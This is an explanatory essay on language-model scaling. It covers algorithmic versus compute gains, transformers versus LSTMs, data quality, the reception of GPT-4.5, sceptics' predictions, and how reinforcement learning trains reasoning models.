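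Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, by predicting runs with more compute or more data than those used in the fit. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. Like the penalty formula, though, it is based on models far smaller than today's largest. The two 2026 papers also seem to give opposite advice about scarce data. Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer epochs, while Bryant and Liu favour smaller models and many epochs as data become expensive. This is probably partly because Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end of training, after any damage from repetition, while Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss reached at any point. Lovelace and colleagues also assume a fixed amount of text, whereas Bryant and Liu let the developer choose between spending money on more text and spending it on compute.

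## How much of the gain came from scale, data and architecture

The scaling laws hold the method fixed, but in practice methods kept changing as compute grew. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 230 models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Compute itself grew roughly ten-million-fold over about a decade. Together, these gains amount to about eleven powers of ten, seven from compute and four from methods. "Methods" here covers everything except the amount of compute, so the estimate doesn't separate the effects of architecture, training procedure and choice of text. Later work suggests that part of the gain attributed to methods should be credited to scale.

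### Recurrent networks against transformers

The best-documented case of an architecture falling behind as it grew is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, instead of using attention to look back at them. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested LSTMs on passages of 1,024 tokens and found that they matched transformers with the same number of parameters on early tokens and did worse only on later ones. This is consistent with the LSTM's design, because its memory has to hold more information as the passage gets longer.

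This comparison was by parameters, so it doesn't show whether an LSTM given, say, ten times the compute at every scale could have kept up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text: single-layer LSTMs, modern transformers, and "retro" transformers with several parts put back to roughly their 2017 form. The largest models had only 20 to 29 million parameters. For each family, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law in compute to the remaining loss.

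| Architecture | Exponent of compute | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | −0.067 | 14.3 per cent |
| Retro transformer | −0.089 | 18.5 per cent |
| Modern transformer | −0.093 | 19.3 per cent |

The LSTM's scaling exponent differs from the transformer's, so its disadvantage grows with scale rather than staying a constant factor. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

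In these experiments, the LSTM's loss kept falling along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of saturation. Likewise, a straight line for transformers shows that scaling them still works, but it can't show that no other architecture would improve faster with scale. The LSTM being overtaken also doesn't suggest that transformers are about to stall.

The two transformers' scaling curves are almost parallel, so the changes that Gundlach and colleagues reverted had saved compute without making performance improve much faster with scale. The researchers infer that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on further refinements.

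Better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap in slope, since researchers know much less about tuning LSTMs than transformers. However, a two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one, so the baseline is less likely to have been badly chosen. The passages were only 128 tokens long, and judging by the earlier OpenAI result, longer ones would probably have put the LSTM at a greater disadvantage. Several other studies found that architecture hardly affects the exponent, but one on speech also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs.

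The larger uncertainty comes from extending the lines to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the move from OpenAI's split between parameters and data to DeepMind's contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues had put its share of nine years' gains at about 20 per cent, a factor of 7, but warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

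None of these factors is precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, with the lines held in place at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. The 3.7 uses DeepMind's original constants for the Chinchilla formula, and the corrected constants of 2024 give about 2.4.

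### Innovations that need scale

Researchers measure an innovation's advantage over an older method by comparing the compute each needs for the same result. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. The innovation is scale-dependent if f changes with C, and scale-independent otherwise. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rises with C.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to be another example. In a "dense" transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grows as a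 power of training compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² operations. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that they may therefore have underestimated how much of the progress depended on compute.

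Such innovations make it hard to divide the credit between scale and ideas. If nobody had had another idea after the transformer appeared, and developers had simply raised compute a hundredfold, the measured advantage over the LSTM would still have grown about sixfold by the exponents above. Someone comparing new models with old ones could easily have recorded this as a sixfold gain from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better algorithms might be only about 20-fold, compared with 3,360-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. The rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain that grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to dense transformers, if the advantage over dense transformers is a constant factor of 2.

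There may be no fact about what share of the progress was due to scale, because the gains from compute and architecture depended on each other. The extra compute would have produced much less progress without the transformer, which would itself have been a useful but fairly modest improvement at smaller scale. A defender of the slogan can say that scaling drew large gains from an old idea for years, but those gains still depended on someone having the idea first.

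The problem is smaller over short periods, when a training budget might triple rather than grow ten-million-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the company would measure a gain of about 3.3 times. To leave out the effect of the larger budget, it could run the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5 times.

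Developers usually test ideas in small runs, where a design that improves faster with scale may show little benefit over the transformer or even do worse. A better architecture could therefore already exist and have failed such a test.

### Better data against better models

The LSTM comparison used one dataset throughout, so it could not measure what better text contributes. In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that varied both the model recipe and the text. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens and, like the text in OpenAI's 2020 study, was selected using Reddit votes. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was far larger and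 much more carefully filtered.

The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

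At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of data improvements were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and six years of model improvements were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains seemed largely independent, so newer data helped old model recipes roughly as much as new ones. When all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset were trained at a slightly smaller budget, adding one number for each recipe to one for each dataset accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

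Measured in compute, however, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The 2025 recipe and text together improved on those of 2019 by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times multiply to 44. Each improvement apparently achieves less when a developer already has the other.

The largest budget was about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's, which biases the comparison against model improvements. Much model research went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting long passages into memory, and that work barely helps in a run this small. The recipes were also all transformers, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, which is the architecture change that matters most in the LSTM study. Its 3.7 measures only the gain from refining transformers.

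The tests may also have favoured data, since a curator can select text that suits a certain kind of question. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with easy questions in everyday English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding test. The experiment covered only public text, left out synthetic (model-generated) data, and ended before the faster fall in loss during 2026.

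*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives direct evidence that filtering, one way of improving training data, loses its value at scale. The researchers took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent of the text. A model with 15 million parameters learned better from most of the filtered versions than from the raw sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more learned best from the raw text after enough passes through the data. Large models even benefited from additional pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because the shuffled pages still show which words occur together.

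Mohri and colleagues estimated from further runs that using no filter might become the best choice for the archive's full 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly three million times the compute used to train GPT-3, so filtering probably still helps today. But its advantage appears to shrink as compute grows, while the advantage of mixture-of-experts increases, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 is a poor guide to the largest models.

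The case for data has other support. Epoch AI guesses that better software, including better data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, which seems far too much for the differences in their algorithms to explain. Epoch credits the best argument that data explains it to Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress came from the training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

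One such technique is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, for 3 per cent of the training compute. But that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT, so some of the gain that researchers attribute to data comes from first scaling up another model. Epoch AI is also not sure that data explains enough of the gain, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

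### Whether the dataset decides everything

A stronger view is that architecture hardly matters in the end. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, jbetker (2023) wrote in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* that models with enough parameters all converge to the same point if they are trained on the same data for long enough. As an example, jbetker reported that image generators built on convolutional networks ended up producing the same images as those built on transformers. On this view, "ChatGPT" and "Claude" really refer to datasets, and everything else is a means of using compute to approximate those datasets efficiently.

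The post reports impressions, without measurements, but some measurements point the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that how well a transformer predicts unfamiliar kinds of text depends almost entirely on its loss on familiar text, and not on its depth or on how long it trained. Data can affect the slope too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on text written by simpler and simpler language models, ending with one that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words. The scaling exponents shifted steadily as the text became simpler. (They also found scaling laws in artificial data without any power-law structure, which is awkward for theories that derive the laws from such structure in language.)

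However, most of this evidence compares one transformer with another. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) made a similar criticism of earlier scaling studies, each of which used a single implementation of the transformer. When researchers compare different designs on the same text, they find large differences. The LSTMs above had the same data as the transformers but fell further behind as compute increased.

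That does not strictly refute jbetker's claim, which is about models with enough parameters and training time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the curves for all three of their families fitted best with an irreducible loss close to 1.9, as would be expected if they were all approaching the same point. But if the fitted lines held indefinitely, which is far from certain, an LSTM would need about ten million times as much compute as a modern transformer to come within 0.1 of that loss. At any realistic budget, the architecture affects how much of the dataset the model learns. The claim of convergence is probably most useful as a warning against expecting much from small changes to a transformer.

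### What counts as one architecture in 2026

If the slogan is about scaling "one architecture", it matters whether developers have kept to one. The makers of the leading closed models publish little about their designs, so the evidence comes mainly from open-weight models. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds GPT-2 (2019) and models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 surprisingly similar in structure. Developers had changed how the network represents word order, adopted a more efficient form of attention and replaced the activation function, a simple operation inside each layer.

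According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture-of-experts transformer. Part of the reason is that developers copy one another. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that Moonshot AI based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's architecture, enlarging it to a trillion parameters, and that Zhipu AI later built DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token's attention covers only a selection of the earlier tokens, into GLM-5.

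Changes to how models are designed and trained have become bolder, after some years in which developers mostly increased model size and data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* already noted this trend in 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's models keep the 2017 transformer but use two compressed forms of attention for very long texts, a new kind of connection between layers, and a different optimizer.

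*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a larger change in architecture. The first 20 of the model's 40 layers encode the text, and most prompt tokens skip the full computation in the other 20. The model has 748 billion parameters, including 196 billion in a component called Engram, but it uses 8 billion per token to process a prompt and 16 billion per token to generate an answer.

Solar Open 2, a 2026 hybrid model from Upstage, uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four layers. These layers condense the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, much as an LSTM does, while the fourth attends to all the earlier tokens. Fixed-size memory, which helps explain why LSTMs fell behind, has thus returned as part of a larger design.

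Whether developers got from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 by scaling one architecture depends on what counts as an architecture. Nearly all of them did if it means a family of networks that stack layers of attention and predict the next token, but none did if it means a completely fixed design. For the question of saturation, it seems more useful to count a change as a new architecture only if it alters the slope of the scaling curve. By that test, the newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order left the transformer the same architecture, while mixture-of-experts did not, if the measurements of Tian and colleagues hold at larger compute budgets. A developer who had kept enlarging a dense network like GPT-2 would have fallen further behind with every increase in compute, although the loss would probably have kept falling. The compressed attention in DeepSeek's models is harder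 to classify because its main purpose is to reduce the resources needed to process long texts, which need not change the slope.

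## GPT-4.5 and the reports of a plateau

In November 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their companies' next models were disappointing, even though they were larger and trained with more data and compute. OpenAI released its model three months later as GPT-4.5. It is still the best-known public test of plain scaling, because OpenAI took a method that had worked and used roughly ten times as much compute.

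### What the employees said

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes the press reports. A quarter of the way through its training, OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, was about as good as GPT-4. It kept improving, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than its developers had hoped. Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 family, was behind schedule, and staff said it performed worse than it should have, given its size and cost.

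These employees were all anonymous, and none gave a loss or an amount of compute. By "disappointing" they meant worse than they had expected, and their expectations may have had little to do with any scaling law.

The heads of the companies disagreed with their staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, but added that progress "could stop at any time" and that he wondered about it with every new model. Others in the industry were less sure. Marcus quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that month that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". He also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that scaling laws are observations and not laws of physics.

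Ilya Sutskever's remarks carried the most weight. He had co-founded OpenAI and done as much as anyone to make scaling its strategy. He told the press that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. He expected progress to continue, possibly through agents, synthetic data and more compute at the time of answering. Sutskever was by then running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which could hardly outspend OpenAI, so he also had a reason to want ideas to matter more than size.

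The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already set out the arguments about a plateau a year earlier in *Will scaling work?* (2023), written as a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic pointed out that Google's Gemini Ultra had used an estimated five times as much compute as GPT-4 but scored about the same on standard benchmarks. The believer answered that Google had probably just not caught up with OpenAI's methods. Outsiders can rarely tell from a single disappointing model which explanation is right, and they faced the same difficulty with GPT-4.5.

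### Size, price and scores

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It has never published the model's size or training compute, but it has given strong hints. In a recorded conversation about the training run, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one was big enough. The name fits a tenfold jump, since by OpenAI's convention a whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is tenfold.

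OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, the document that accompanies a new model, described it as more natural to talk to, with broader knowledge, better "emotional intelligence" and fewer hallucinations (confident false statements). Altman called it "a different kind of intelligence" with "a magic to it". These qualities are hard to measure, and sceptical commentators asked which objective benchmark showed them.

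Better numbers came almost two years later, in November 2026, when Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's private code. The following month, Kaplan compared them with scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Faisal (2026) reports the figures for both models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The GPT-4o prices below are for the version used in ChatGPT.

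| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Loss on OpenAI's code | about 0.904 | about 0.876 |
| The same as perplexity | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Capabilities index | 127 | 137 |
| Price of a million input tokens | $5 | $75 |
| Price of a million output tokens | $15 | $150 |

A request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost about 1.25 cents with GPT-4o and 15 cents with GPT-4.5. For twelve times the price, GPT-4.5 was 3 per cent better at predicting code and scored ten points higher on the index.

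GPT-4.5's ten-point gain over GPT-4o was a good result for a model without special training in reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that the best score among such models rose by 6 points a year after September 2024. At that rate, a ten-point gain would take twenty months, but GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o.

But OpenAI had already found a cheaper way to reach that level. Its reasoning model o1, on sale since December 2024, scored 142.5 with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o. Even o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, scores 136.6 on Epoch AI's version of the index, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4.5's score. (The two versions of the index seem close, since o1 scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's.) Customers therefore had little reason to pay for GPT-4.5 unless they valued qualities the index doesn't measure.

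### Whether the scaling law failed

Employees' descriptions of Orion roughly match what they should have expected if the scaling law still held. With DeepMind's 2022 constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss (the part above the floor), and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.71. Patel estimates that GPT-4 used a hundred times GPT-3's compute. If GPT-3's reducible loss is set to 1, GPT-4's should be about 0.5, and a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should reach about 0.35. The loss falls by 0.5 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the larger model, so even if the law held perfectly, Orion's gain over GPT-4 would have been less than a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.

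The progress report from a quarter of the way through is just as unsurprising. If the full run had ten times GPT-4's compute, a quarter of it had two and a half times GPT-4's. The rest of the run would increase compute only fourfold, enough to cut the reducible loss by about a fifth. GPT-4 had used about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, so a tenfold increase would be expected to bring a smaller improvement.

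A proper test would compare GPT-4.5's loss with a forecast that OpenAI had made before training, based on much smaller models. OpenAI published such a test for GPT-4, whose performance it had predicted from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it has not published one for GPT-4.5. A member of the GPT-4.5 team later said that loss had always scaled predictably, which suggests that the result did not surprise the team much, though a team member is hardly a neutral source.

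The published losses allow a cruder check, on which GPT-4.5 does less well. If it had ten times the effective compute of GPT-4o (compute adjusted for better methods), DeepMind's constants imply that it should have removed 29 per cent of the reducible loss. The actual drop was 0.028, which would put GPT-4o's reducible loss at about 0.10 and the floor for this code at about 0.81. OpenAI has probably reached a lower loss than that since. If the fall of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured began near GPT-4o's level in February 2026 and lasted until November, the loss reached about 0.79. In that case the floor must be lower than 0.81, and a tenfold increase in effective compute should have lowered the loss by more than 0.028.

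The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. One is that GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 and used better methods, so GPT-4.5's effective advantage over GPT-4o may have been well under tenfold. The other is that GPT-4.5 did not have enough good text. The GPT-4.5 team said that compute was the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that data became the tighter one in some respects starting with GPT-4.5. Employees also told reporters in 2024 that training on synthetic text had made Orion too similar to earlier models. A lack of data would be consistent with the scaling law, which has a separate term for data, but it would make a bigger model a worse investment. DeepMind's constants come from web text and much smaller models, so this evidence is too imprecise to distinguish between the explanations.

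The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports his suspicion but mostly doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so comparisons with GPT-4 are less reliable than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which share a tokenizer. Code may also be an unfair test for a model that OpenAI advertised for its broad knowledge, but this problem is probably minor, because Ivanov found that the losses of open-weight models on code and on web text are closely correlated.

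Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, which was larger. OpenAI did not reach a similar loss again until GPT-5.5. People cite GPT-4.5 more often than any other model as proof that bigger pretraining runs had stopped working, but it is the only model from those years for which OpenAI clearly made the run bigger, and its loss fell. OpenAI was mostly working on something else for the models that showed little improvement.

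OpenAI may instead have tried to scale up pretraining and failed. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before March 2026, then applied two years of research all at once. GPT-4.5 falls within those two years, so this account holds only if GPT-4.5 counts as a failed attempt, in the sense that the large run worked but OpenAI could not afford to build on it. That seems plausible given the model's price, because a reasoning model has to produce huge amounts of text during reinforcement learning, and every token from a model that large is expensive.

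Of the three explanations for the disappointment, poor value for money has the best support. Diminishing returns explain much of the rest, since late steps on such a curve lower the loss by only a few per cent. There is no good evidence that the scaling law itself failed. But value for money depends on the alternatives. Without reasoning models, GPT-4.5 would have been OpenAI's best model in early 2025, and people might remember it as an expensive success.

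### The shortage of text

The data shortage was the sceptics' most quantitative argument, and Patel gave the fullest version of it in the sceptic's half of the debate. Patel extended the scaling curves to the point where a model could write a text as long as a scientific paper that nobody could tell from a human's, which would take about 10³⁵ operations. Efficient training splits extra compute about evenly between parameters and text, so half of the extra orders of magnitude have to come from more text. By this reckoning, developers had 100,000 times too little text.

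The figure is easy to reconstruct. At twenty tokens per parameter, 10³⁵ operations would train a model with 29 quadrillion parameters on 580 quadrillion tokens. A hundred-thousandth of those tokens is about 6 trillion, a plausible estimate of the good text available in 2023.

The sceptic warned against assuming that a few clever tricks could close a gap of five orders of magnitude. Repeating data would gain at most a factor of 16 if the constant in the effective-data formula is 15, leaving a gap of about 6,000-fold. Adding images and sound would give a one-time gain. A new architecture would have to improve on the transformer by more than the transformer had improved on the LSTM, and that advance had taken over twenty years. That left only synthetic data and self-play, in which models generate their own training material. The sceptic saw no evidence that these worked at scale, and said nobody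 had shown that reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities.

The believer replied that reinforcement learning needs something to reward, so it is nearly useless on a task that a model never gets right. A model that manages a long proof once in a hundred attempts can learn from that one success, then succeed ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and go on to harder problems. The model also doesn't need to judge its own work perfectly, as long as judging a solution is easier than finding one. Amodei had told Patel much the same thing in less detail. He said there were many sources of data and ways to generate more, and guessed that data "will not be a blocker". Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right. He saw little hope for language models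 if self-play and synthetic data failed.

The sceptic was right that good text would become scarce, as the reports about Orion and the GPT-4.5 team's comments both say. But the shortage did not have the predicted effect, mainly because reinforcement learning worked. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 came with no real change in pretraining loss, so it cannot have come from more web text.

The estimate of 10³⁵ operations has held up less well. According to Faisal, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, which is a billionth of the estimate. At twenty tokens per parameter, 10²⁶ operations require about 18 trillion tokens, or three times the 6 trillion above. Developers could close that gap by training on the same text three times, with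 very little loss of quality.

Research-level work also did not require anything close to 10³⁵ operations. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with a computer-checked proof of the main result. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into that model, but a data centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would need about three million years to reach 10³⁵. The estimate may still be roughly right for a model that learns only by imitating text, but it was wrong to assume that a model could become able to do research only that way.

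### What Marcus predicted

Marcus made his case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (March 2022), before most of the money was spent. He argued that the scaling laws measured word prediction, not the deep comprehension that real AI would need, and that the benchmarks meant to measure comprehension were easy to game. He also wrote that the scaling laws, like Moore's law (the long-running trend in computer chips), could stop holding. Altman replied on Twitter: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

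The second of these warnings was reasonable, and Nadella repeated it almost word for word in 2024, but the title was a bad forecast. GPT-4 came out a year later, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the previous two. The speed-up began around April 2024, half a year before the press reports of a plateau.

In February 2025, eight days before GPT-4.5 came out, Marcus made the case more strongly and with more evidence. Elon Musk's Grok 3 had used fifteen times as much compute as Grok 2 and still made the same kinds of mistakes. When Marcus tried it, the model invented an earthquake in Montana and could not label the parts of a bicycle. OpenAI had just published a roadmap, and Marcus and Stanford's language-processing group both took it to mean that the company no longer expected to reach AGI by enlarging its models.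 Marcus argued that if half a trillion dollars of investment had not made the models reliable, more investment of the same kind was unlikely to.

He also predicted that extra computing time would help reasoning models for a while on some problems, but probably would not be enough. He noticed that every company was demonstrating the same two subjects, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so produce unlimited training data. He doubted that the method would work as well in the open-ended real world.

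The part of this prediction that said reasoning would help only for a while and only on some problems has held up poorly in mathematics, where models now answer questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. The other part is harder to judge. A proof assistant can reject a false proof, so a model that is often wrong can still produce a correct one by trying again. No program can check a medical diagnosis or a business plan this way, and chatbots still give wrong answers to simple factual questions. Marcus would need to say how reliable a model must be, and on which tasks, before anyone could tell whether he was right.

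In December 2025, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had won. He cited the mood at that year's NeurIPS conference, where Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, had criticized the current approach in a keynote. He also cited surveys in which most companies saw little return from generative AI. Marcus said more data had not fixed the problems with hallucination, reasoning and generalization to unusual cases. He wanted researchers to learn from human cognition and to build systems with explicit symbols, causal reasoning and models of the world.

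Marcus is right about the strictest version of the slogan, that scaling pretraining is enough, since no leading developer still relies on pretraining alone. But few careful people ever defended that version, and its failure does not establish that his alternative is needed. The recent results in mathematics came from neural networks trained with far more reinforcement learning. Marcus could fairly answer that many of these models write their proofs in Lean, a formal language that a conventional program checks step by step, and that combining a neural network with a symbolic checker is close to what he had been asking for. However, the developers did not have to build symbols into the network itself.

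### LeCun and Sutskever

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, was among those who mocked Marcus in 2022. He was a critic of language models himself, but he rejected the idea that deep learning as a whole had stalled. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he had argued that text leaves out what everyone knows about the physical world. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too, and LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, so that specific forecast failed, but learning to act in the physical world may still take more than text.

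LeCun also argued, in talks from 2023, that small errors must add up because a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending the answer off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Reasoning models routinely notice a mistake and go back, which breaks the second assumption, and their long answers would be almost worthless if the argument held as stated.

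Sutskever's position is the hardest of the three to assess because he made the fewest checkable claims. In a November 2025 interview, he described an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with very large computers. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what models could do, and said that models generalize far worse than people.

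Within months OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than it had in years. That counts against anyone who took Sutskever to mean that pretraining could bring no further gains. Raschka calls pretraining merely "boring", with gains from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that began the faster fall as the product of two years of research, according to gw. If that research is the main cause, Sutskever's account of research taking over from size looks fairly good, although the research improved pretraining, the method he had expected to end.

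The optimists' record is also mixed. Amodei's guess about data was right. Altman's claim that there is "no wall" holds for abilities in general, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to buy GPT-4.5. Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 was at best premature.

The increases in compute that both sides were arguing about have mostly not happened. By the figures above, GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4 about a hundred times more, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations has only about three times GPT-4's compute, compared with the 10,000 times that Patel's believer imagined. Nobody has yet tested what that much compute would do. At Anthropic, at least, most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from getting more out of each operation.

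## Reasoning models and the scaling of reinforcement learning

OpenAI surpassed GPT-4.5 at lower cost with models whose pretraining was almost unchanged. It spent the extra compute on reinforcement learning and on letting the models write a long chain of thought, which is text in which they work through a problem before answering. These are called reasoning models. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024 and released o3 in April 2025.

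### How a base model learns to reason

OpenAI has never published the algorithm behind o1. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the training algorithm, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts the same problem several times, and its attempts differ because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes. A program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average score. With two right answers out of eight, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. The training program then makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token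 in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the weights. DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the scores and limits how far one adjustment can go. Pretraining adjusts the parameters in much the same way, except that the text comes from people and the weight is never negative.

Nobody grades the individual steps, but if attempts in which the model rechecks its arithmetic succeed more often, training makes rechecking more common. If the model always gets a problem wrong, or always gets it right, every attempt at that problem has a weight of zero. So the base model has to succeed sometimes, as Patel's believer said. This is probably the best argument for Pachocki's view that the intelligence comes from pretraining.

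To test how much preparation a base model needs, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, as the online tutorial *Test-time compute* describes. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

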